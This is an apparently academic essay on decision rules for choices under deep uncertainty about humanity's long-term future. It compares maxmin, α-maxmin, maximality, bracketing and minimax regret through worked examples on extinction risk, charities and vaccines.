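Even someone with a complete theory of value might have no precise value for survival. "Humanity survives" describes an enormous number of possible histories. We understand the ones we can think of too coarsely to give them exact values, and most have never occurred to anyone. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, calls this problem unawareness. He argues that expected value should therefore be an interval. In his view, more thought wouldn't reveal a true figure within the interval, because neither our evidence nor our principles of reasoning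 determine one.

DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to any other. To justify a preference, they would need reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give one action the higher expected value. He thinks our understanding of our effects on the whole future is too coarse to provide such a reason. Altruists can still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion.

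DiGiovanni rejects the objection that unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out, because not knowing their direction is different from knowing that they balance. Someone who discovers a new harm should also revise their view of the effects still undiscovered, and then has no reason to expect an exact balance. He also replies to the objection that we manage everyday decisions despite their unforeseen effects. In everyday life, he says, we understand the mechanisms much better, while altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of medieval altruists who, wanting to improve the distant future, might have tried to spread Christianity by force without ever considering the benefits of science.

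The step from a wide interval to no preference is the most doubtful part of the argument. If two policies expose humanity to the same unforeseen events, their values rise and fall together, so each might be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000 while one is always better by 1. The argument works only if the unforeseen effects differ between the policies by enough to change which one is better. DiGiovanni believes they do, but allows that disagreement about this rests partly on intuitions that are hard to spell out.

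His argument doesn't use the maxmin rule, but unawareness is an especially serious problem for rules of that kind. The ends of the interval depend on the best and worst histories it covers, and nobody can say how good or bad unimagined histories are.

### How a range of values affects the choice

In the earlier example, extinction is worth 0 and survival is worth between −20 and 100. A programme would raise the chance of survival by 0.01. The government could instead spend the money on a sure benefit for people alive today, worth 0.3.

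If survival is worth *v*, the programme adds 0.01*v*, which is anything from −0.2 to 1. A maxmin chooser compares −0.2 with 0.3 and rejects the programme. Under the α-maxmin rule the programme scores

α × 1 + (1 − α) × (−0.2) = 1.2α − 0.2,

which is more than 0.3 if α is above 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. An ambiguity-neutral government funds the programme, and a moderately averse one may not.

The government gets the same result here whether it applies the rule to its own contribution or to how well the world goes. If the initial chance of survival is 0.80, the world's expected value runs from −16.2 to 81 with the programme and from −15.7 to 80.3 with the sure benefit. The threshold is again 0.42, because the value of survival that is worst for the programme is also worst for the world.

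Extinction is no longer the worst possibility, so a cautious chooser can prefer it. Between certain extinction and certain survival, a maxmin chooser picks extinction, because its value of 0 is higher than survival's lowest value, −20. Anyone with α above 1/6 picks survival. Pettigrew's risk-averse donors reached a similar conclusion to the maxmin chooser's, but only with particular probabilities for happy and miserable futures. A maxmin chooser prefers extinction whatever those probabilities are, as long as at least one admissible value for survival is below zero.

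A maxmin government that cares about the state of the world would even pay to reduce the chance of survival. Lowering that chance from 0.80 to 0.79 raises the world's lower expected value from −16 to −15.8. But the government would gain more from improving the worst future. Raising the lowest value of survival from −20 to −19 would raise the lower expected value by 0.8, four times as much. This caution therefore gives a stronger reason to guard against bad futures than to reduce the chance of survival, provided the government knows how to guard against them.

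### Matching rival value scales

The upper end of 100 came from assuming that achievement has a weight of at most 1. If the government also allows weights up to 8.5, survival could be worth as much as 1,000. The programme then adds between −0.2 and 10, and the threshold for α falls to 0.5/10.2, or about 0.05. A government with an α of 0.1, which is strongly averse to ambiguity, would have rejected the programme before but now funds it.

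Better forecasts can't settle whether the government should admit the higher weight, because a weight on achievement doesn't predict anything. A forecaster who gives rain a 10% chance day after day can turn out to be badly wrong, and all probabilities share a scale from 0 to 1, which weights on achievement lack. Two people who put the weight at 1 and 8.5 could agree on the probability of every future event and on how much happiness and music each history contains, and still disagree about how much survival is worth.

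The choice of unit is even more arbitrary when the two ends of the range come from separate moral theories. Suppose survival is worth −20 on a pessimistic theory and 100 on an optimistic one, and the sure benefit is worth 0.3 on both. Multiplying all the optimistic theory's values by ten would change none of its recommendations. Survival would then be worth 1,000 on that theory and the sure benefit 3. But when we combine the two theories into one range, this rescaling lowers the threshold for α from 0.42 to about 0.07.

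We could instead rescale the pessimistic theory so that survival and extinction differ in value by as much as they do on the optimistic one. Survival is then worth −100 or 100, and the sure benefit is worth 1.5 on the pessimistic theory and 0.3 on the optimistic one. A government that applies the rule to the value of the world now needs an α above about 0.78 to fund the programme, even though the same option is still better on each theory and there is no new information about the future.

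Matching the theories at something they both value, such as saving a life today, assumes that they care about it equally. But "equally" has no clear meaning until we have chosen a common unit, and the theories often disagree about how much one life matters compared with humanity's future.

The choice of zero also matters, though it was a harmless convention when the values were fixed. Suppose we set survival at 0 and let extinction vary from −100 to 20, so that the gap between the two outcomes covers the same range as before. With a 0.80 chance of survival, the lower expected value is now −19 with the programme and −19.7 with the sure benefit, so the maxmin chooser funds the programme it previously rejected. The choice reverses because a cautious person avoids the ambiguous outcome, which is survival when the value of extinction is fixed and extinction when the value of survival is fixed.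 A government that considers only the difference it makes avoids this problem, since that difference depends only on the gap, but it still has to choose a unit.

### Complete ignorance of the future's value

A person who has no idea whether the future will be good or bad could use a single probability function instead of a range. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) examines this approach under "strong axiological cluelessness", where we know nothing about the net value of the future thousands or millions of years from now. Every utopia then has an equally plausible dystopia, so we should treat positive and negative totals as equally likely, and the long-term future has an expected value of exactly 0.

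Kruus argues for taking this seriously by citing the poor record of long-range forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. Yet the usual estimates of the future's value assume that people's lives will be good, on average, for at least 100 million years.

To see the practical effect, Kruus reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what it costs to reduce the risk of extinction from disease. They consider spending $250 billion on health systems, which they expect to cut the risk this century by 1% of its present size. Their formula is

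cost per life-year = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*),

where *C* is the cost, *N* the expected number of such catastrophes in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each and *R* the proportion of the risk removed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set *L* at 10¹⁶, almost all of it in the distant future. On five of their six estimates, the investment then costs less than $100 per life-year, which is roughly what the best global health charities achieve according to the charity evaluator GiveWell.

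If the distant future is worth nothing on balance, only the 8 billion people alive today count. At 50 life-years each, *L* falls to 4 × 10¹¹, and every cost estimate rises by a factor of 25,000. Kruus reports that the investment then matches the health charities on only one of the six estimates. The work is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, so that count deserves some caution, but the rise in cost follows directly from the formula.

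This result depends on an exact balance between good and bad futures. Kruus finds that if the probability of a mostly good future is 50.1% instead of 50%, the investment beats the charities on four of the six estimates. A simplified version with two futures shows why. If the future is worth 10¹⁶ with probability *q* and −10¹⁶ otherwise, its expected value is (2*q* − 1) × 10¹⁶. At *q* = 0.501, this equals 2 × 10¹³, fifty times the value of all the life-years of people now alive.

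Kruus asks how probable a good future must be for the future to have an expected value of 10¹⁴, the lowest figure that Greaves and MacAskill use. This threshold depends heavily on how many people there will be. In the simplified version, with one unit of value per person, it is 100% for 10¹⁴ future people, 50.5% for 10¹⁶, and 50.005% for 10¹⁸.

No one could justify a difference of a tenth of a percentage point from the record of forecasting. DiGiovanni's objection to cancelling also applies, since ignorance of the sign doesn't show that good and bad futures are exactly balanced. Someone who accepts this might replace the symmetric probabilities with a range from −10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶. The α-maxmin score of the long-term future is then (2α − 1) × 10¹⁶, the same formula with α in place of *q*. A government with α at 0.501 would give survival enormous importance, while one with α at 0.499 would score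 the long-term future at −2 × 10¹³ and prefer extinction, even after counting the lives of everyone now alive. The result now depends on the government's attitude to ambiguity, whereas in Kruus's calculation it depended on a belief about the future.

### When the future has no expected value

Even a very wide range has ends, but Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the future may have no expected value at all, even for someone with precise probabilities and a precise value for every outcome. He assumes that a life matters equally whenever it occurs, that an outcome's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and that the better of two options is the one with the higher expected value.

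Decision theorists have studied gambles with this problem for some time. In the Pasadena game, the outcomes are 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum of the series approaches about 0.69. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, so adding the same terms in another order can give any total. The game has no correct order, so it has no expected value, even though every possible outcome is finite.

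Wilkinson thinks the real future could be like this. He imagines humanity spreading into separate clusters of life, perhaps in different galaxies. As the universe expands, the clusters move too far apart to affect each other, so no single disaster can reach them all. Each cluster may die out or found a new one, and he assumes founding is at least as likely as dying. The total years lived in all the clusters are then certain to be finite, but very large totals remain fairly likely. He also assumes at first that life is as likely to be bad on average as good.

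In place of the complicated distribution this produces, Wilkinson uses a simpler one with the same important properties, which he calls the Aquila game. The probability density of a total value *v* is

*p*(*v*) = *a* / (*b* + |*v*|√|*v*|),

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. For large *v* this is close to *a*/*v*^1.5. Multiplying by *v* and adding up the contributions of good futures up to some limit *X* gives roughly 2*a*√*X*, which grows without end as *X* increases. Bad futures contribute the same amount with a minus sign. If we cut off both sides at *X*, they cancel and the total is 0. If we cut off the good futures at *X* and the bad ones at 4*X*, the total is about −2*a*√*X*, which becomes as negative as we like. So the answer depends entirely on where we stop counting.

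Even if we doubt this model, giving it any probability above zero leaves the future as a whole with no expected value either. Wilkinson uses this point to answer the objections that growth might not last for ever and that some physical event could destroy all the clusters at once. We can't be certain that these objections are right, so the model still has some probability. This one speculative assumption therefore has far more influence than the member with the hidden flaw had over the choice between Hold and Change, where each option still had a score. Here, expected value theory can't even rank saving a child's life above doing nothing, or rank two breakfast cereals as equal when neither affects the future.

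One option is to accept an attitude to risk that gives less weight to each further unit of value as outcomes become extremely good, and to each further unit of harm as they become extremely bad. The totals can then become finite. Wilkinson notes that this attitude would have to be imposed from outside, whatever the chooser's own feelings about risk. He prefers to extend expected value theory to cover these cases.

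In Invariant Value Theory, Wilkinson arranges an option's outcomes from worst to best, leaves out an equal share of probability at each end, say the worst 1% and the best 1%, and calculates the expected value of the rest. He then repeats the calculation with smaller and smaller shares. If the results approach a limit, that limit is the option's value. The Aquila game has a value of 0, because its two sides cancel at every step, and any option with an ordinary expected value keeps it. To compare options that have no limit, Wilkinson lines up their outcomes from worst to best, takes the difference at each point, and trims the ends in the same way.

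Wilkinson argues that trimming equal shares from both ends, rather than twice as much from one end as from the other, is not arbitrary, because only equal trimming gives every symmetric gamble the value at its centre, which anyone attracted to expected value should want. A more serious problem is that the extended theory violates independence, the standard axiom about mixtures that Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened. He accepts this because any theory that kept the axiom would have to give up some other plausible condition.

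Under the extended theory, raising the chance of survival is good if good futures are even slightly more likely than bad ones, and bad if they are even slightly less likely. If the two are equally likely, the future is worth 0, the same as extinction in Wilkinson's example, so raising the chance of survival is neither good nor bad. Wilkinson expects good futures to be more likely, because future people will probably try to make their descendants happy and will have better means of doing so.

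If he is right, any increase in the chance of survival is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. In the Aquila model, each time we cut the amount trimmed from the ends to a tenth, the calculated advantage of the higher survival chance grows about tenfold. Even if the increase is only one in a trillion, this advantage eventually exceeds the value of saving a billion lives. Wilkinson calls this implication "perhaps surprising and counterintuitive", but suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory shares it.

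Suppose a government's set of probabilities includes one function on which good futures are slightly more likely and another on which bad ones are. A small increase in the chance of survival is then better than any finite benefit on the first function and worse than any finite loss on the second. Neither the sure benefit of 0.3 nor a benefit of 300 billion could affect the choice. The α-maxmin rule can't settle it, because a weighted average of an infinite gain and an infinite loss is undefined for any α between 0 and 1.

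## Rules that require agreement across the set

Some decision rules still work when one end of a range is an infinite gain and the other an infinite loss, because they never average the two ends. They reject an option only if an alternative is better under every probability in the set, and they permit any option that remains.

### Three ways to reject an option

Under maximality, a person may choose an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value on every member of the set. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, an online discussion, calls maximality a natural extension of expected value and tentatively traces it to the economist Amartya Sen. E-admissibility is stricter, because it permits an option only if, on at least one member, no alternative has a higher expected value. Interval dominance is more lenient than maximality, because it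 rejects an option only if the option's highest expected value across the set is below some alternative's lowest.

Maximality permits every option that E-admissibility permits, since an option that is best on one member of the set can't have an alternative that beats it on all of them. Maximality also rejects every option that interval dominance rejects, because an option whose highest expected value is below another's lowest is worse than that other option on every member.

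Maximality and E-admissibility permit different options in the following invented case. One of two diseases is coming, and a government can afford only one defence. It can stockpile a vaccine against the first disease, stockpile one against the second, or build shelters that give humanity a 0.40 chance of survival in either case. A vaccine guarantees survival if it matches the disease and is useless otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the first disease is coming, and suppose the evidence allows any value from 0 to 1.

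| Defence | Expected value | If *p* = 0 | If *p* = 0.5 | If *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vaccine | 100*p* | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Second vaccine | 100(1 − *p*) | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Shelters | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The better vaccine is always worth at least 50, so the shelters are never the best option and E-admissibility rejects them. The first vaccine is worse than the shelters when *p* is below 0.4, and the second is worse when *p* is above 0.6. Neither vaccine beats the shelters on every member of the set, so maximality permits them, while maxmin requires them.

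If the government can toss a fair coin to choose between the vaccines, maximality rejects the shelters as well, because the toss gives a survival chance of exactly 0.50 whatever *p* is. Troffaes makes the same point about the certain payment of 2.35 in his coin example. A 20% chance of the bet on tails and an 80% chance of the 3-or-2 bet have a combined expected value of exactly 2.40, so perhaps nobody should accept 2.35. He shows that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when the chooser can randomise freely, and also when there are only two options. The argument from randomising is less persuasive if the government can change its mind after the toss, because it is then left with one vaccine, which may be worse than the shelters.

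Interval dominance permits more because it ignores how the options' expected values vary together across the set. Shield, the programme that removed a tenth of a risk between 1% and 20%, had an expected value between 82 and 99.1, while doing nothing had one between 80 and 99. Shield is better by between 0.1 and 2 on every member of the set, so the other two rules require it, but interval dominance permits doing nothing because the ranges overlap. Troffaes suggests interval dominance mainly as a quick first filter. With a hundred options, finding both ends of every range takes 200 calculations, while comparing every pair for maximality takes 9,900.

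In the main example, all three rules permit both Hold and Change, because Change is better than Hold if its survival chance is above 0.80 and worse if it is below, and the set includes members of both kinds. For the same reason, adding the model with the hidden flaw, which made an ambiguity-neutral government switch to Hold, has no effect here. Better evidence can narrow the choice by removing members from the set, which never adds to the permitted options.

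### How one member can block a verdict

Suppose instead that the evidence had put Change's survival chance between 0.82 and 0.96. All three rules would then require Change. If an analyst added one model on which the chance is 0.79, maxmin would require the government to switch to Hold, while maximality would allow either option. Under maximality, one such model is enough to make Change optional, no matter how many other models give Change a better survival chance than Hold, or by how much.

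A single member's veto can also keep a bad policy permissible. Feast, which spends the defence budget on celebrations, was worse than Hold on every member of the set until the government added the doomsday hypothesis, on which Feast is better by 0.01. Maxmin then required Feast. Maximality is an improvement because it also permits Hold and Change, but it still permits the government to abandon its defences.

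The stakes determine how small a disagreement can block a verdict. Suppose a policy produces a near-term benefit *b*, and on the member that is worst for it, it raises the chance of extinction by ε. If extinction would destroy value *V*, the policy's expected value on that member, compared with doing nothing, is

*b* − ε*V*.

The policy is compulsory only if this figure is positive, so the near-term benefit is not enough to make it compulsory once ε*V* exceeds *b*. If *V* is ten billion lives and *b* is a thousand, this happens for any ε above one in ten million.

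| Lives lost in extinction | Largest ε that a benefit of 1,000 lives can outweigh | Largest ε that a benefit of 1 million lives can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |

The same arithmetic permits harmful policies. With ten billion lives at stake, a policy that kills a thousand people is permissible if, on some member of the set, it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in ten million.

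A veto requires a member of the set on which the policy itself makes extinction more likely. Uncertainty about the size of the threat isn't enough. The risk of extinction could be 1% or 20%, but if the policy leaves it unchanged on every member, the choice still depends on the near-term benefit. Few policies can avoid a veto because, as with maxmin, the effects that matter are too small for anyone to rule out.

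### Mogensen's two charities

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) uses this kind of reasoning to challenge a seemingly easy comparison between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes mosquito nets, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved a young child's life for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people who want to do the most good should give to a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation, because saving a life is better than granting a wish.

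Mogensen replies that this is true only if everything else is equal, and that the nets also have indirect effects. When fewer children die, the population may grow, or parents may respond by having fewer children. Studies differ on which effect is larger. A larger population may use up resources and damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. Any of these changes could slightly affect the chance of extinction. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that reducing this chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. He concludes that possible long-term effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the charities.

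His next premise is that the evidence about those effects is too poor for precise probabilities, so a donor should have a set of probabilities instead. He uses "Naïve Response" for the claim that the donor can simply maximise expected value.

The argument also needs that set to be wide enough to include a member on which Make-A-Wish does more good. Mogensen admits that he can't prove this. He accepts James Joyce's counterexample to the proposal that the set should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. In the example, a coin with a black side and a grey side is drawn at random from an urn. For every coin in the urn that favours black, another favours grey equally strongly. The drawn coin could have almost any bias, yet the symmetry of the urn makes the probability of grey exactly 1/2. Mogensen knows of no general rule to replace the proposal. He relies on the intuition that our evidence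 about the charities is poor enough for the set to be that wide, and thinks people who deny this have the burden of proof.

Finally, he argues that maximality is too plausible to rule out. If it is correct, a donor who cares only about doing good may choose either the nets or Make-A-Wish, because each is better on some member of the set.

Mogensen defends the last premise by comparing maximality with its rivals. He says maxmin requires extreme pessimism, which a rational person may adopt but surely doesn't have to. It can also require people to pay to avoid free information. He objects to E-admissibility because no single member of the set supports both of the common choices in Ellsberg's urn, bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III. This objection is weak, since maximality and E-admissibility agree whenever there are only two options. Both allow a person to choose I and then IV but don't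 require it.

His objection about changing menus is better. In the vaccine example, E-admissibility permits the shelters when either vaccine is the only alternative, but forbids them when both vaccines are available, even though the government still has no reason to prefer either vaccine to the shelters.

Maximality has trouble with sequences of choices. In a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, the probability of some claim is between 0.1 and 0.8. Bet A pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10, so maximality permits a person to decline A and then decline B. But taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Defenders of maximality must say that a series of permissible choices can add up to an irrational plan. A maxmin chooser who thinks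 ahead avoids the problem by accepting A, knowing that they will then accept B to secure the $5. E-admissibility has the same trouble as maximality.

Donors have more than two charities to choose from. On a member where nets do harm by increasing the population, a family planning charity might do more good than Make-A-Wish. If some alternative beats Make-A-Wish on each member, but no single alternative beats it on all of them, E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish and maximality does not. Mogensen doubts that suitable alternatives exist, because family planning has uncertain side effects too. He also doubts that maximality would require anyone to fund work on preventing extinction, since there is little evidence that such work succeeds.

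He doesn't insist that maximality is correct. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them, takes the distant future into account and reflects how deeply uncertain we are.

### The dispute over maximality

The philosopher Richard Chappell objects in the comments on *Summary: Maximal Cluelessness*, an online digest of the paper. He imagines a For Malaria Foundation that undoes the work of the Against Malaria Foundation. If the paper's argument is sound, a rational and benevolent donor could support it, which he thinks is surely false. He would therefore reject the intuition that deep uncertainty requires a wide set of probabilities. Mogensen replies that he partly agrees but would instead blame the decision rule, maximality. He still thinks the evidence leaves open probability functions on which the nets do harm, but he thinks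 maximality gives those functions "too much of a say".

Another commenter worries that maximality would make almost any choice permissible. People deciding whether to have children often have strong reasons on both sides, and social science seldom shows that one public policy is better on every reasonable assumption. The worry is most serious where the stakes are large compared with what we know. Maximality still settles many everyday decisions, because the members of the set differ too little to change which option is best.

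DiGiovanni defends the refusal to rank such options. He holds that altruists may prefer one action for its consequences only if it is better under every reasonable way of filling in the details they don't know. A preference that depends on an arbitrary way of filling them in is itself arbitrary. He would reject Chappell's appeal to the obvious answer, because nobody can directly perceive which action has better consequences overall. We have to infer it from beliefs about those consequences, and he thinks the whole future is too complex for us to trust our intuitions about the total.

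He has a similar answer to people who say that intuitions must be at least slightly better than guessing. An intuition is one more piece of evidence, which we would still have to weigh against reasons to suspect bias. Donors do have to choose something, but that doesn't give them an altruistic reason for one choice over the other. Another objection is that people with incomplete preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. He replies that this objection assumes they must ignore their earlier choices when making later ones, which he finds much less plausible than his own standard.

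These replies explain why a donor might have no reason to prefer one charity, but they don't show that every member of the set should have a veto. Suppose the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk is between 0.45 and 0.65, and a government can support a pause, oppose it or do nothing. If supporting a pause is worth 100 when the pause is successful and −100 when it is harmful, and opposing it has the opposite value, then supporting it has an expected value between −10 and 30, and opposing it between −30 and 10. Maximality permits all three options even though most of the range favours the pause, just as it would if the range ran from 0.01 to 0.99.

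Critics conclude that maximality uses only the two ends of the range and discards the information the range was meant to preserve. They compare its use to motivated reasoning, because anyone who wants to keep an option permissible need only find one plausible assumption that favours it, without asking how likely that assumption is.

The complaint is fair about the decision itself, but maximality isn't equivalent to believing that the odds are even. A government that put the probability at exactly 0.5 would be indifferent, so an extra benefit of 1 from supporting the pause would be enough to make it support the pause. Under maximality, the benefit would have to exceed 20, because at a probability of 0.45 supporting the pause is worth −10 and opposing it is worth 10. Evidence that raised the lower end of the range from 0.45 to 0.51 would make support compulsory, while a government whose range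 started at 0.01 would need much more evidence. Until such evidence arrives, maximality gives the government no guidance, even though most of its range favours the pause. Rules that weight the probabilities in the set would take this into account, but DiGiovanni would ask what justifies the weights.

### Setting disputed effects aside

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), including DiGiovanni, try to restore the case for mosquito nets without giving up sets of probabilities. They accept that maximality is the right rule for someone who goes by total consequences, but propose a different theory of what to choose, which they call "bracketing". Under this theory, a donor should set aside the effects on which members of the set disagree and decide by the rest.

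Their illustration is a simplified version of Mogensen's example.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | The future if resources run out | The future if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose resources run out with probability 0.3 if the donor pays for a wish, and with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 if the donor pays for nets. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and anywhere from −60 to 30 for the nets, so maximality permits both. The nets are better for the future on some probabilities in the set and worse on others, so the donor sets the future aside. Without it, the nets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1, so the donor should buy nets.

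Kollin and colleagues start the range for the nets at 0.3 instead of 0.2. Their example then doesn't work, because the wish is at least as good for the future on every member of the set and better on most, so there is no disagreement to set aside. Starting the range at 0.2 gives the example the disagreement they want.

In the simplest version of the theory, called "bottom-up" bracketing, the donor considers beneficiaries one at a time. This can go badly wrong. Suppose one option gives Ada 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cleo, depending on an event of unknown probability. The other gives Ada nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cleo would get nothing under the first. The members of the set disagree about which option is better for Ben and which is better for Cleo, so the donor sets both aside. That leaves only Ada, who does better under the first option. The theory therefore favours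 the first option, even though it is certain to produce a total of 11 and the second is certain to produce 20.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer "top-down" bracketing. The donor looks for groups of beneficiaries about which the members of the set agree and which can't grow without losing that agreement. If one option is at least as good for every such group and better for some, the donor chooses it. Here the members of the set agree about Ada, Ben and Cleo taken together, so the donor sets nobody aside and chooses the second option. In the donation example, the largest group contains the two children, and the donor still chooses nets.

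Sometimes the groups conflict, and bracketing then gives no answer. It also can't decide between Hold and Change if everyone's welfare depends only on whether humanity survives. In that case, the members of the set disagree about which policy is better for each person, so there is no group left on which to base a decision.

A more familiar objection is that bracketing can rank options in a circle. In this example from Kollin and colleagues, nobody knows the probability of an event, and there are two beneficiaries.

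| Option | First person | Second person if the event happens | Second person if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between A and B, the members disagree about the second person, so the ranking depends on the first person and A wins. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because C is so much better for the second person in both cases that the members agree about the total. A person who starts with A could then accept a slightly worse version of it, because they expect to trade A for B later if they refuse, and they rank even the worse version above B.

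Kollin and colleagues respond by requiring the person to plan ahead. The person first discards any plan that the members agree is worse than another workable plan, then applies bracketing. Every member ranks C above the slightly worse version of A, so the person never accepts that trade. This prevents the loss but sometimes requires choices that bracketing alone would forbid. Kollin and colleagues aren't confident this is the best solution, and suspect it mishandles decisions about whether to gather more information.

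The philosopher Brian Hedden also objects that if we can't say which option is better for one person, the reasons concerning that person aren't exactly balanced, so a small benefit to someone else needn't settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because on their theory a disputed effect provides no reason at all. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but they still need a positive argument for ignoring the effect. Their main argument is that the theory fits the common intuition about nets.

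The theory also depends on how we divide up the beneficiaries. Our actions affect who will be born, so it is hard to say what a policy does for a particular future person. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead. But it isn't obvious why a region should matter morally, or why the right choice should depend on where we draw its boundaries.

Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over work on the distant future. They argue that efforts to prevent extinction can backfire. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. If these efforts do more harm than good according to some members of the set, bracketing removes the future from the comparison. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set is that wide, at least for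 work on the risks of AI, but Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident.

Bracketing can give an extreme member of the set even more influence than a veto. Suppose a donor must choose between a project that will certainly save a thousand people alive today and a programme that, according to every member, lowers the chance of losing ten billion future lives by one in a thousand. The programme saves ten million lives in expectation, so maximality and bracketing both require it. If we add one member on which the programme raises that chance by one in a billion, maximality permits either choice. Bracketing now requires the project, because the project is better for every group on which the members agree. The donor must then abandon the programme because of a possible harm of ten expected lives.

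## Rules that limit the influence of extreme assumptions

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that maxmin, α-maxmin and maximality give one or two extreme probability functions too much influence. For example, α-maxmin gives a tax policy no credit for doing better than its rival in moderate cases. Theorists have proposed several rules that reduce the influence of extreme functions, but most need information that a set of probabilities doesn't contain.

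### A best estimate mixed with the worst case

Ellsberg proposed one such rule in 1961. He thought that people who bet on red instead of black don't actually expect the worst. They have a best estimate of the probabilities, but they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than the estimate implies. According to *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, the size of this adjustment depends on how confident they are in the estimate. The rule gives each option the score

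ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lower expected value),

where ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. In Ellsberg's urn, the best estimate for black is 1/3 and the lowest possible chance is 0, so anyone with ρ below 1 prefers to bet on red.

Suppose the government's best estimate of the survival chance under Change is 0.83. Change then scores 83ρ + 70(1 − ρ), which is more than Hold's 80 if ρ is above 0.77. If the government includes the model with the hidden flaw, on which the survival chance is 0.50, ρ must be above 0.91 for Change to score higher. A government with ρ at 0.85 therefore switches from Change to Hold. If ρ is above 80/83, or about 0.96, no pessimistic model of Change could make the government switch to Hold as long as its best estimate stayed the same.

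The doomsday hypothesis, on which everyone dies under either policy, distorts the choice less here than under α-maxmin. Hold scores 80ρ and Change 83ρ, so the government follows its best estimates rather than the most optimistic assumption in the set. It also rejects Feast, the policy of spending the defence budget on celebrations, unless ρ is almost zero.

But the rule requires a best estimate, which the evidence may not support. It also gives the lowest member the same weight, 1 − ρ, whether it is a serious scientific hypothesis or one that hardly anyone believes.

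### Regret, with and without weights

A government can also compare options by how much it might lose by choosing the wrong one. An option's regret on a member is the expected value lost by choosing it instead of the best option on that member. Under minimax regret, the government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, trace the idea to Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage.

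If the survival chance under Change is 0.70, choosing Change means giving up 10. If it is 0.96, choosing Hold means giving up 16. Change has the smaller maximum regret, so minimax regret selects it. Adding the new model raises Change's maximum regret to 30, and the rule then selects Hold. When there are only two options and one has a known expected value, minimax regret is equivalent to comparing that value with the midpoint of the other option's range. The new model therefore affects this rule just as it affected an ambiguity-neutral government under α-maxmin.

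Unlike α-maxmin, minimax regret disregards hypotheses that make every option equally bad. On the doomsday hypothesis, a government that chose Hold or Change would regret only missing the celebrations, which are worth 0.01. The largest possible regret from choosing Feast is about 86, so the government rejects it.

A disadvantage is that the choice between two options can depend on a third. Suppose the government is using the original set and someone proposes building bunkers, which work well if Change works badly and badly if Change works well.

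| Policy | Expected value if Change is at its worst | Expected value if Change is at its best | Largest regret without Bunkers | Largest regret with Bunkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 80 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Change | 70 | 96 | 10 | 25 |
| Bunkers | 95 | 40 | – | 56 |

The government now switches from Change to Hold because of a policy it has no intention of adopting.

Halpern and Leung weight each member by its credibility, from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most credible. They multiply the regret on each member by its weight before looking for the largest. In their example, a delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs. The fall has broken one cupcake if the stairs are ten feet high and ten cupcakes if they are fifteen feet high. The customer will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten.

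| Action | Value if one is broken | Value if ten are broken | Largest regret at first | Largest weighted regret after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 3,855 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check the box | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

With equal weights on the two hypotheses, the robot should check the box. Suppose a passer-by then tells it that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 90% if one cupcake is broken but only about 35% if ten are. Halpern and Leung multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescale so that the largest weight is 1. The weight on ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39, and the robot should continue. With an unweighted set, the message makes no difference, because each hypothesis still assigns probability 1 to its own number of broken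 cupcakes. This would be true even if the passer-by had said that the first 990 were intact.

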